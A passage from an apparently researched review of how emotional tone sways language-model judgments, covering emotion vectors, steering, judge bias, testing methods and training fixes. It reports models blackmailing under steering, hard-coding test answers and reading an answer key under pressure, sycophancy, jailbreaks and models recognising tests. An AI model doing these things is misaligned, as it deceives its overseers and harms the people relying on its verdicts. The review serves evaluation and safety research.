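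After Claude Sonnet 4.5 had learned to predict text, the developer's further training made vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" more active just before its replies, and "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" less active. The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts (a correlation of 0.90). When a user called the model basically perfect, the version without this further training said it was flattered, while the finished model replied that it didn't think this was accurate. Differences in this stage of training could help explain why models from different developers respond so differently to tone, but a comparison within one model can't establish that.

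### Emotion vectors in open models

Outside researchers have found similar structure in other models. They usually find the direction along which the 171 vectors differ most, then check whether it matches people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The direction of second-greatest difference often corresponds to how intense or energetic an emotion is. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the extraction on Gemma 2 27B with 205,200 new stories. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used two smaller models and only nine stories per emotion. The table gives the correlations with people's ratings.

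| Model | Pleasantness | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The figures for the two smaller models come from whichever layer gave the best result, so they are somewhat inflated. The results for pleasantness are still consistent. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different method, based on the distances between representations, and also reports that pleasantness and intensity organise the emotions in three other open models.

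The evidence for intensity is weaker. Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated, because the correlation appeared only in late layers and only when all 171 emotions were included. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the correlation depended on which model had written the stories. When Apertus-8B wrote them, neither model's correlation exceeded 0.21.

Hollowell also found that much of the structure is present before the model considers any context. Every model starts by assigning each token a fixed list of numbers, and in Gemma 2 27B these lists alone gave a correlation of 0.48 with pleasantness. Part of the apparent emotional structure therefore reflects which words resemble each other. But the later layers strengthen this structure considerably, and the Tylenol test in Claude can't depend on emotion words.

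The evidence on steering in open models is weaker. *Gemotions*, a hobby project, repeated the blackmail test on a compressed version of Gemma4-31B. The model blackmailed in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 82% with "calm" added and 91% with "calm" subtracted. All three changes were in the expected direction, but with 100 runs per condition, even the gap between 82% and 91% could be due to chance. The high starting rate also left little room for an increase. The large effects found in Claude may depend on the model, the scenario or details of the method.

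### Small models under pressure

*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) varied what the user says and examined the model's activity, rather than adding a vector by hand as steering does. Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small open model, received four programming tasks that are impossible as stated, such as adding up any list of numbers in a fixed amount of time. After its first attempt, it got feedback in one of eight styles, including calm, shame, urgency and pressure, with 20 conversations per style.

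In 11 of the 20 conversations under pressure and none of the calm ones, the final answer showed signs of a shortcut, such as hard-coding the expected results of known tests. The model reported that the task was impossible in 7 of the calm conversations and in none under pressure.

Little of this difference can be attributed to emotion. The pressure message included permission to take a shortcut ("A narrow shortcut is acceptable"), while the calm one included a request for the most truthful answer. The scoring also weakens the comparison. A program counted phrases such as "narrow shortcut" and "visible tests", and the pressure message contains both, so a model that merely repeated the user's words would have counted as taking a shortcut. The shame message and a message about senior leaders watching gave no permission, and neither produced any shortcut phrases. Usman also concludes that explicit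 permission matters more than general stress.

A more objective sign of cheating is code that passes the tests the model has seen but fails hidden ones. The model wrote such code in 3 of the 20 conversations under pressure, in 1 of those with leaders watching, and in none of the others.

The size of the change inside the model doesn't explain its behaviour well either. Usman compared the model's activity after each style of message with its activity after the calm one. Urgency caused the largest change but led to shortcut phrases in only 3 conversations, while pressure caused the smallest change and the most shortcut phrases.

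Usman then added the difference between pressure and calm to the models' activity while they chose between an honest option and a shortcut. In the larger Qwen 3.5 2B, this raised the probability of the shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7%, and steering towards calm lowered it to 44.8%. In the 0.8B model, pressure instead lowered the probability from 15.8% to 11.8%, and calm raised it to 27.2%. The test used only four questions, so neither result is reliable.

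### A direction for bias in LLM judges

Xu and colleagues studied the internal activity of three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B) as they graded answers. They added irrelevant cues, such as a note that most reviewers disliked the answer, and selected the answers whose marks changed by at least two points. For each cue, they compared the judge's activity with and without the cue, just before it gave its mark, and reduced the differences to a single direction.

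In Llama-3.1-8B, adding this direction while the judge read an unaltered answer reproduced the bias. The direction for bad reviews moved the marks by about 3.4 points on the ten-point scale, while random directions of the same size moved them by about 0.3. The direction for a note saying that no human had reviewed the answer moved them by 1.1 points, compared with 0.2 for random directions. Subtracting the direction from altered answers undid 52% to 62% of the shift for the three cues that Xu and colleagues tested this way. They present steering as a way to study the mechanism, not to correct the bias.

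The directions for different cues overlap. When the researchers replaced one cue's direction with another's, it had roughly 40% of the effect, still well above that of a random direction. The judges seem to have something like a tendency to give lower scores that is shared across cues, plus a part specific to each cue.

This is good evidence that researchers can control a judge's bias from inside the model. Xu and colleagues say that such a direction is sufficient to produce the bias, but that they haven't shown that the bias normally arises this way. Their study also provides little evidence about emotional tone, because tone had hardly affected the marks and was not among the cues they steered. Tone had this small effect even though the negative rewrites could be strongly worded. Their example, an answer about a man lying in a forest, includes a complaint about "wretched, damp moss" and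 a question about how this could be any clearer. Since the angry and sad rewrites used by Lukassen and colleagues reversed most verdicts, judging answers in pairs may contribute more to the effect than the amount of rewriting does, although the two studies also used different judges.

### From a user's tone to a verdict

The emotion-vector explanation is plausible because users' messages activate the vectors and steering with the vectors changes what the model does. But these results come from separate experiments. Steering may also involve larger internal changes than ordinary tone produces, and the largest effects are on blackmail and cheating in a single model from 2025.

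Sofroniew and colleagues come closest to connecting the prompt, the vector and the behaviour. They ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each and found that the "desperate" vector was more active on the versions that led to more blackmail. This is only suggestive, because there were just six prompts and they may have differed in other ways that affected both the vector and the behaviour.

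Saim and Jiang measured verdicts without looking inside the models, so several mechanisms could explain their results, such as inferences about the facts or learned associations between words. Emotion vectors would probably be active in all of these cases, so finding them active wouldn't show which mechanism produced the verdict, or whether the verdict depended on the vectors.

A better test would start with cases where an emotional passage changes a model's verdict and a neutral passage of the same length doesn't. Researchers would rerun the emotional version while removing the emotion vector from the model's activity. If the verdict returned to the neutral one, and removing random directions of the same size had no such effect, the tone must have worked at least partly through the vector. *The Assistant Axis* used a similar method to limit models' drift, but the direction it controlled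 wasn't an emotion, and it didn't test verdicts.

The test requires access to a model's internal activity, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial models. Qwen-3-8B would be a good model to start with because its weights are public and its moral ratings shifted strongly in Saim and Jiang's experiment.

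## How to test whether a model's judgments are consistent

Testers have to show that tone changed a model's verdict before they can trace the effect inside the model. Suppose a shop refunds faulty goods but not accidental damage, and uses a language model to decide on refunds. A customer writes that the zip on a new jacket broke within a week. A tester wants to know whether the customer's anger affects the decision.

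### Paired versions and neutral controls

The tester starts with two versions of the letter that give the same facts about the jacket, but in one the customer adds a furious paragraph about the courier. Both versions use the same case because, if the tester compared real letters from angry and calm customers, the angry customers might have had worse jackets.

The angry letter is also longer, and extra text can change a decision whatever its tone, so the tester needs a neutral control, such as a calm paragraph of the same length about the same courier. If the calm paragraph changes the decision as often as the angry one, anger isn't the cause. Saim and Jiang compared prompts that opened with "Feeling pride" to prompts with no added words, so the shifts they measured include any effect of adding an opening phrase. A version beginning "On a Tuesday" would have shown the size of that effect.

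Chun and Elkins kept their neutral passages within 10% of the length of the hardship stories. But a passage about a botanical garden differs from a story about losing a home in subject as well as emotional tone. This difference matters little when the result is close to zero. If they had found a large shift, they couldn't have told whether the distress or the mention of money troubles caused it.

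### The noise floor

Next, the tester runs each version several times, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. This happens even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most probable token. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four LLM judges ten times each at this setting. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped between runs, depending on the judge and the benchmark, mostly on close calls. The cause may be tiny rounding differences when a provider's computers process many requests together, though Ayyagari did not test this. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs.

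The noise floor can be much higher. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, and ran the same setup three times. The overall scores were close, at 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but any two runs disagreed on an average of 21.2% of prompts about which answer won or whether they tied. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Most were moves into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched winners.

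A noise floor measured on one set of cases or with one prompt can't be used for another. When GPT-4.1 called a tie, a rerun changed the outcome 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% when it clearly preferred one answer. When Yorke asked for the verdict without reasoning, the noise floor fell from 21.2% to 5.6%. An emotional letter may also have a different noise floor from a neutral one, so the tester should measure both.

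Yorke subtracts the average of the two noise floors from the flip rate. Switching from the usual instructions to the verdict-only ones changed 41.6% of outcomes, so the excess is

$$41.6 - \frac{21.2 + 5.6}{2} = 28.2 \text{ percentage points}.$$

*JudgeSense* (2026) describes a similar correction in research on safety judgments, where researchers count flips only above a judge's own baseline.

### Why shifts and flip rates need each other

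In Chun and Elkins' study of rule-bound decisions, 194 of the 6,734 pairs flipped (2.9%), 88 towards approval and 106 away from it. Because these flips mostly cancel out, they would change the approval rate by less than 0.3 percentage points, so comparing only approval rates would miss nearly all of them.

The significance of the 2.9% flip rate depends on how often the model's answer changes when the same prompt is repeated. If a model approves a case with probability $p$, two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. A model that gives its usual answer 98.5% of the time therefore gives different answers in about 3% of pairs, so all 194 flips could be due to chance. But if repeated neutral prompts always gave the same answer, the stories would have changed 194 decisions.

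Chun and Elkins attribute the flips to chance. The near-symmetry fits that explanation, but it could also arise if the stories helped some applicants and hurt others. They ran every version 20 times, so they could compare the neutral runs with one another to see how many flips occur by chance.

The excess over the noise floor has a simple meaning when there are two possible decisions. Let $p$ be the probability of approval with the neutral passage and $p'$ the probability with the emotional one. If the runs are independent, the expected flip rate minus the average noise floor is

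$$\big[p(1-p') + p'(1-p)\big] - \big[p(1-p) + p'(1-p')\big] = (p'-p)^2.$$

The excess is therefore the squared change in probability, averaged over cases. Squaring removes the direction, so opposite changes can't cancel, but it also makes small changes look tiny. Two invented models show the difference:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in approval probability | 50% to 60% in every case | 20% to 80% in half the cases, 80% to 20% in the rest |
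| Shift | +10 points | 0 |
| Flip rate | 50% | 68% |
| Average noise floor | 49% | 32% |
| Excess flips | 1 point | 36 points |

Testers need both measures. Excess flips alone would make it seem that Model A barely responds to tone, although it approves ten more people in every hundred, and the shift alone would not show Model B's problem at all.

### A changed fact

A model that approves every refund would pass all these tests. The tester therefore adds a positive control, a letter in which the customer admits catching the zip in a car door. That fact ought to change the verdict, so the control rules out a model that gives consistent verdicts only because it ignores the letter.

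In Chun and Elkins' positive controls, the share of correct decisions ranged from 66.4% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 94.8% for DeepSeek V3. Both models shifted by only 1.1 points with the hardship stories, but this small shift is better evidence of good judgment in DeepSeek V3 because it did better on the controls.

A positive control would also help explain GPT-5.1's small shifts in the moral stories, which could come from robustness or from insensitivity. If its rating of the puppy purchase fell sharply when the breeder kept dogs in filthy cages, the model would at least be responding to facts, but it could still miss what a feeling implies. Testing for that requires a pair in which the feeling is clearly evidence, such as fear that shows a driver knew the brakes were failing.

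### Human judgments of the same pairs

The angry paragraph may contain something relevant that the tester overlooked. For example, a customer who rages about a courier throwing the parcel over a fence has also mentioned a possible cause of the damage. Testers can ask people to judge the same letters to help catch this. If careful readers also change their decisions, the two versions probably differ in more than tone.

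Each person should see only one version, and the groups need many more people than Saim and Jiang's four raters. Chun and Elkins say the most important next step is to test their scenarios on people.

Human judgments can be wrong. Chun and Elkins cite an analysis of 48 studies that found that evidence still influenced jurors who had been told to disregard it. A model that shifts as much as people do may be making the same mistake.

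### Equivalence testing

An ordinary significance test checks whether a shift differs from zero. A nonsignificant result is weak evidence that there is no shift, because a small study can miss a large one. According to Chun and Elkins, a comparison with 20 runs per version can reliably detect only shifts of about 44 percentage points or more.

Equivalence testing checks whether the shift is small enough to ignore. The tester first sets a tolerance, the largest shift that would be acceptable in practice, then sees whether the whole confidence interval lies inside it. Chun and Elkins set theirs at 3 percentage points in either direction. The table shows this test applied to five of their results.

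| Result | Shift and 95% interval | Differs from zero? | Conclusion with a 3-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, all models | −0.1 (−1.7 to +1.4) | no | negligible |
| Immigration cases, all models | +0.8 (+0.4 to +1.1) | yes | real but negligible |
| Story among the facts, no rule against it | +2.4 (−1.1 to +5.8) | no | undecided |
| Mistral-7B, main experiment | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.5) | yes | real, size undecided |
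| Llama-3-8B, immigration cases | +6.1 (+3.2 to +8.7) | yes | too large |

Chun and Elkins describe the third result as within the tolerance, but only the estimate is, not the whole interval. The immigration results show why each model needs its own test. The average across eight models passes easily, but a lender or agency using Llama-3-8B would have a problem.

The tester has to fix the tolerance in advance, since almost any result can look negligible if the tester widens the tolerance afterward. Chun and Elkins justify a tolerance of 3 points by comparing it with existing practice, such as the disagreement of about 5% between people who assign emergency priorities. The right tolerance depends on the use. For a lender with 100,000 applications, a 3-point shift means 3,000 more or fewer loans. The tolerance limits only the shift, so excess flips need a separate limit.

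If about a third of applicants succeed and the true shift is zero, keeping the interval within 3 points of zero takes roughly 1,900 independent answers per version. Repeating nine cases hundreds of times would produce that many answers, but the result would be precise for those nine cases and weak evidence about others.

### Option labels and other trivial edits

Changes that carry no meaning can affect a verdict as much as tone does. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave models dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the model must choose which of two groups should die. Replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed 53.2% of Llama-2-7B's answers, 38.3% of Mistral-7B's, 36.4% of Llama-3-8B's and 19.8% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Llama-3.1-70B gave the same answer across 16 trivially different wordings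 for only 12.6% of the dilemmas, and the smaller models did so for almost none.

The models sampled their answers with some randomness, and Oh and Demberg don't report how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated. However, changing only the punctuation between the instructions and the cases altered about 11% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers. That 11% includes changes due to chance, so chance probably explains no more than about half of the 19.8%.

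They also found that a preference for a label can look like a moral value. In an earlier study's data, "Case 1" spared the older people about three times as often as it spared the younger ones. Llama-2-7B tended to choose "Case 1", so it appeared to favour the old. A tone test would have the same flaw if it always labelled the emotional answer "B".

Newer models have related problems. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models about moral dilemmas, sometimes whether they approved of an action and sometimes whether they opposed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning, had a bias of −0.91 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible. The bias was mostly towards the word "no" and partly towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, seemed almost unbiased in this test (−0.08). Reversing the question was not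 enough to reveal its bias, but when Huang used neutral labels, it favoured whichever option gave an affirmative verdict, by 0.42.

Labels don't create a false tone effect as long as they are the same in the calm and emotional versions. They can still hide a real one or exaggerate it. A model that almost always answers "(B)" has no room to respond to tone, while a model that the labels have brought close to an even split may flip at a slight cue. Huang's formula for the effect of wording makes this clear:

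$$P(\text{endorse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is how strongly the model favours an action, $m$ is how much the wording shifts that preference, and $s$ is how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other. If $m$ and $s$ are both 0.1, changing the wording raises the probability that the model chooses the action from 27% to 73% in an evenly balanced case ($\theta = 0$). In a clear case ($\theta = 0.8$), the probability stays above 99.9% with either wording, even though $m$ is the same.

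A test of clear cases can make a susceptible model look robust. Only three of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for Gemini 3 Flash, and Huang concludes that its near-zero average hid two large, opposing biases. GPT-5.4-mini also showed almost no effect, but 17 of the 18 were close calls for it, so it really was robust to the wording. Tests of tone should likewise include cases that are close calls for the model.

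The placement of instructions can also change a model's judgments. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested GPT-4.1 on Reddit disputes. The model gave the same verdict in three identical runs on 96.1% of posts, but moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 39% of its verdicts on a sample of 100. The narrator's attitude had a far smaller effect.

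A tone study with a single wording therefore measures the effect of tone only under that wording. Another wording could give a larger shift, none, or one in the opposite direction. The remedy is to test every tone with several wordings and both orders of the options, then report the shift for each. Sauter and Schirmer did much of this for their dilemmas.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring, such as programs that look for an exact answer. When a language model scored the answers instead, the results varied much less between wordings. The questions had right answers, so a scorer could recognise a correct reply in any form. Rigid scoring doesn't explain Oh and Demberg's results well, because they discarded answers that their program couldn't read and counted only clear changes of choice. *JudgeSense* notes that a model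 used as a scorer may also be sensitive to wording.

Testers can avoid option labels by having the model answer in its own words. In Huang's experiment, classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of such answers, and the decisions closely matched the models' ratings. But testers still have to ask for a decision. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva supplied only the Reddit story, with no question or instructions, the share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and many replies contained no verdict.

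### Consistency checks when nobody knows the answer

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) shows how to find errors even when no one can say which verdict is right. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives 40% instead, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

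In general, the tester needs a relation $P$ between questions that guarantees a relation $Q$ between their correct answers:

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \Rightarrow Q(y_1, y_2, \dots).$$

A model whose answers violate the consistency condition $Q$ has made a mistake somewhere. Fluri and colleagues used this kind of test on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any person. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling shouldn't change who is winning. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of 200,000 positions, and by more than 0.75 in 0.02%. A search designed to find failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling. A tone test on randomly chosen letters could likewise miss rare, severe failures.

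Other checks test whether a model's judgments follow an expected order. GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after Fluri and colleagues added crimes to the record. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether moral rankings are transitive. A model that considers cruelty worse than dishonesty, and dishonesty worse than disrespect, should consider cruelty worse than disrespect.

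The simplest test is to change the emotional tone of a message and check that the model's verdict stays the same, but this is valid only if the emotion is irrelevant to the judgment. Comparing how the model ranks cases within each tone avoids this problem. For example, the tester can write a calm and a frightened message from a patient with mild chest pain, then write both again with severe pain. Even if fear should affect the rating, severe pain should never be rated less urgent than mild pain in the same tone. If the model does this over repeated runs in the frightened messages but not in the calm ones, the fear has interfered with its use of the medical facts.

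### What a consistent model can still get wrong

A model can pass every check and still judge wrongly. In Yorke's experiment, 26.4% of prompts had the same outcome in all 17 runs across eight sets of instructions, but Yorke points out that those outcomes could still be wrong. A judge that always prefers the longer answer can make the same mistake every time. Changing a fact catches a model that ignores everything, but not one that applies a bad rule to the facts.

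A short test is also weak evidence of how a model will behave in a long conversation. Geng and colleagues found that models' actions changed more as persuasion continued, so a model that ignores one angry paragraph may still be swayed by thirty angry messages. The tester should ask the same refund question after calm and angry conversations of several lengths.

A model might also recognise a test and answer more carefully than it would answer a customer. Research on tone offers little direct evidence of this, but some tests make their purpose obvious. Chun and Elkins' main prompt labelled the hardship story "INADMISSIBLE NARRATIVE (DO NOT USE FOR DECISION)". The shift stayed small without that label, but the tidy list of rules and facts could still have looked like a test. Well-known dilemmas are a further problem because, as Huang acknowledges, they may have appeared in the models' training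 data.

The shop can make the test harder for the model to recognize by inserting the angry and calm paragraphs into real customer letters. In separate runs, it can also ask the model whether each letter looks like part of a test. If anger changes the decision only in letters the model judges to be real, an obviously artificial test would understate the effect of anger.

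## Ways to reduce the effect of tone

Suppose the shop finds that furious letters get fewer refunds than calm ones about the same jacket. It can reword its instructions to the model, change the steps that lead to a decision, train the model further, or alter the model's internal activity while it runs. The shop can do the first two with any commercial model. The other two need more access to the model, and most of the research on them concerns cues other than emotion.

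### Instructions and written criteria

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to judge what a letter says and ignore its tone. Evidence on similar instructions is mixed. A warning to disregard earlier scores helped the judges in Kapetanovic and colleagues' study with marketing messages but not with a summary. In Chun and Elkins' study, the hardship stories had little effect even without an instruction to ignore them.

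Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Framing Matters* that telling a model to be objective can make framing change more of its decisions. They retold decision scenarios from ethics, medicine, law and personal life in ways meant to preserve the facts, by stressing particular values, stressing short-term or long-term consequences, or making the options more vivid. The small and now old models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B changed 28.6%, 21.9% and 32.3% of their decisions. When instructed to evaluate the case objectively, they changed 50.7%, 52.3% and 53.1%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or a third-person view also raised these rates.

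These increases are hard to interpret because the instruction may mostly have changed the models' answers in general. With the instruction, the flip rate was close to a half for every kind of retelling, which is about how often two unrelated answers to a two-option question disagree. Even the vivid versions reached this rate, though they had flipped only 9% to 17% of decisions without the instruction. Hwang and colleagues note that such prompts often shift the models' answers to the original cases too. A fair test would compare the calm and emotional versions under the same instruction.

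A general instruction telling the model to rely on its values worked better. In the system prompt, it lowered the flip rate to 20.8% for Llama and 22.0% for Qwen. Mistral's rate fell less, to 21.0%. In the user's message, whether before or after the case, the instruction helped only Qwen, and less than it did in the system prompt.

Written criteria split one overall judgment into separate checks. The shop's model could answer whether the fault appeared within a year and whether the letter mentions an accident, and ordinary code could then apply the refund rule. An angry paragraph can still distort one of those answers, but the decision no longer depends on a general impression of the customer. Chun and Elkins' results for rule-bound cases are encouraging, though they didn't run the same cases without rules. Written criteria also leave less room for discretion, and a vague one such as "substantial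 progress" still requires the model to make a broad judgment.

### Restating the case neutrally

A developer can also have one model rewrite the letter in plain language and another judge only the rewritten version. Dokme and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this, since neutral rewriting restored most of the accuracy that open models had lost. However, their problems contained no feelings that mattered to the answer.

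Rewriting also changes decisions by itself. Hwang and colleagues found that plain paraphrases flipped between 11% and 23% of decisions on average, depending on the model and the part of the text, though some of those flips were due to chance. A shop that restated only the angry letters could replace the effect of tone with an effect of rewriting, so it should restate the calm ones too.

Restating a message in neutral language can remove emotions that are relevant to the judgment. Suppose an employee writes, "He kept joking about my body, and I laughed because I was terrified of losing my job." A neutral version might read, "The manager repeatedly joked about the employee's body. The employee laughed." A model given only the neutral version could conclude that she didn't mind, because it leaves out the fear that explains her laughter.

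A more careful instruction would be to keep feelings as reported facts ("she says she laughed because she feared losing her job") and remove only their intensity. The rewriting model then has to decide which feelings matter, and tone may distort that decision too.

### A judge that never saw the conversation

The direct way to keep earlier turns from affecting a judgment is to send the question and any relevant material to a new session or a separate model, without the earlier conversation. For example, if someone asks about a colleague's rude email after a long talk about a divorce, that session or model receives only the email and the question.

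Two findings indirectly support asking the question in a new session. Samanta and colleagues found that conversation biases models in favour of the person they talk to, and GPT-4.1 was better at correcting old labels when it wasn't shown them. Neither experiment isolates emotion. A direct test would ask the same question in a new session and at the end of angry and calm conversations.

The possible loss of information is a bigger problem than the extra model call. For example, a patient may have mentioned a blood thinner twenty messages before asking about a bruise. If the first model summarizes such facts for the judge, its sympathy for the user can affect what the summary includes and leaves out. Passing on the original documents avoids that problem but exposes the judge to any emotion in them.

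### How consistency training works

Consistency training teaches a model to answer alike when a prompt changes only in ways that should not matter. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general objective as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\big[\,d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\,f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a case, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two ways of presenting it. $f_\theta$ is the model's answer or its internal activity, whichever should stay the same, and $d$ measures the distance between the two results. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the average distance small.

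A training pair from Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, shows the steps for the version that works on answers:

1. The developer asks the model a plain question: "What is 2+2? (A): 5, (B): 4." The model answers B, and the developer saves the answer.
2. The developer adds a cue in front of the question: "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
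3. Fine-tuning makes the saved answer more likely in response to the longer prompt.

If the saved answer consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the quantity to reduce is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid \text{prompt with cue},\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

If the cue has lowered the probability of "B" to 0.3, that token contributes $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$ to the loss. If training then raises the probability to 0.9, the token contributes 0.11.

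Applied to tone, this method would use the calm refund letter in place of the plain question and the furious paragraph about the courier as the cue. Nobody has to know the right verdict, so the method is attractive for judgments where the correct answer isn't known. But the model also learns to repeat any mistake it made on the calm letter.

### Results on sycophancy

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, now a very old model, to ignore a user's suggested answer. They chose the suggestions at random, so some were correct. If all of them had been wrong, the model could have learned to contradict users instead of ignoring their suggestions.

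Before training, a suggestion made the model choose a particular wrong answer 23 percentage points more often. After training, the effect fell by 86%, to 3 points, on types of question that had not appeared in training.

The training also reduced the average effect of eight other biases it hadn't covered, from 43 to 27 points. Fine-tuning on the model's own plain answers, without any cues, lowered it to 38, so about a third of the improvement came from the extra training itself. The model gave way to "Are you sure?" 17% of the time instead of 50%, but a flawed argument for a wrong answer still had an effect of 59 points, down from 67. Swapping the order of two answers changed its preference almost as often as before.

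Training with many paraphrases of the cue reduced the average effect of the other biases by 37%, compared with only 20% for training with a single wording. A developer training against anger should therefore use many kinds of angry passage. Chua and colleagues' results suggest that such training might also help with fear or grief, but none of the nine biases they tested was emotional.

Irpan and colleagues tested newer models, up to Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also trained models to match internal activity instead of answers, reducing

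$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\text{prompt with cue}) - h_{\text{init},t,l}(\text{plain prompt})\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $h_{t,l}$ is the activity at token $t$ and layer $l$, and "init" marks the model before training. They compared only the tokens at the end that both prompts share.

Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally, and neither noticeably lowered scores on a general knowledge test. Drawbacks appeared when Irpan and colleagues used consistency training against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Training on answers cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused substantially more harmless requests that looked harmful. They warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant details might learn to ignore too much. A medical assistant, for example, could disregard a patient's real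 alarm.

### When the calm answer is wrong

Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreak examples in which the model had behaved well on the plain prompt. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested consistency training without good plain answers to learn from. They first fine-tuned open models to be sycophantic, so that a model might confirm a user's claim that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14 (it is 7). Consistency training then increased sycophancy by an average of 10.0 percentage points when it matched the models' answers and 18.8 when it matched their internal activity.

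They explain that these models' answers to the plain prompts were often already sycophantic, so the training reinforced the sycophancy. The effect depends on the starting model, though. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions, which had only learned to predict text, but had almost no average effect in the versions trained further as assistants. Africa and Mani recommend testing for such problems again after consistency training.

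Developers should check a model's verdicts on calm customers before training it to treat angry customers the same way. If those verdicts are too harsh, the training will only make the model equally harsh on both groups.

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes training a model toward a different target, the answer it gives most often across several wordings of a prompt. The training also improved agreement on prompt formats the model hadn't seen. For tone, a developer could use the majority verdict across calm, sad, angry and cheerful letters as the target, without deciding which version counts as neutral. But if most emotional versions shift the verdict in the same direction, the majority will be wrong too.

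### Training against frustration

The closest tests on emotion are about the feelings a model expresses, and most don't measure how it judges a case. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user reject every answer from Gemma 3 27B for 20 turns, with messages such as "I don't think that's right, try again". The model often became visibly distressed. For training, they paired these conversations with calm replies the model had given when it saw only the original request.

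The table gives the percentage of replies at turn 20 that another model scored 5 or higher out of 10 for frustration. The requests were kept out of training.

| Training | Open-ended requests | Trick puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 89.3 |
| Ordinary instruction examples | 78.4 | 46.7 |
| Consistent answers | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Consistent internal activity (three versions) | 84.8 to 89.6 | 86.7 to 94.7 |

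Matching answers removed the distress completely, while matching internal activity mostly made it worse. Gautam and colleagues suggest that this is because frustration develops in the replies, but internal activity is matched on the text that both prompts share. Both methods worked on sycophancy, so developers can't assume that a method that works for one cue will work for another.

The experiment is unusual in covering a long conversation, but the user expressed no strong feeling. It shows that training can keep a model's own tone steady under rejection, but not that it would stop an angry user from affecting the model's judgment.

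*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) connects frustration with behaviour. Repeated rejection made Gemma 3 27B more likely to break rules, and the rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning the model on its own narrated solutions lowered both its frustration and its rule-breaking, even when the fine-tuned and original models continued from identical conversations. The paper describes these results as preliminary.

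*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Gemma on calm examples did not reduce its negative emotions, but training it on preferences between pairs of replies did, without lowering its scores in mathematics and reasoning. The preference training prevented the model from spiralling into distress but did not help it recover from a highly negative state. Users may therefore still need to start a new session when a conversation has already gone badly.

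### Steering the model while it runs

Sauter and Schirmer, whose dilemmas added vivid suffering to the case for breaking a moral rule, also tried to control that effect from inside Llama-3.1-8B. For each dilemma $i$, they recorded the model's activity at the end of the plain prompt, $h(x_i)$, and of the emotional one, $h(x_i')$. They then averaged the differences:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\big(h(x_i') - h(x_i)\big)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

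The weight $w_i$ is the increase in the probability of breaking the rule, or zero if the probability fell. Dilemmas in which the emotional description caused a larger increase therefore counted more.

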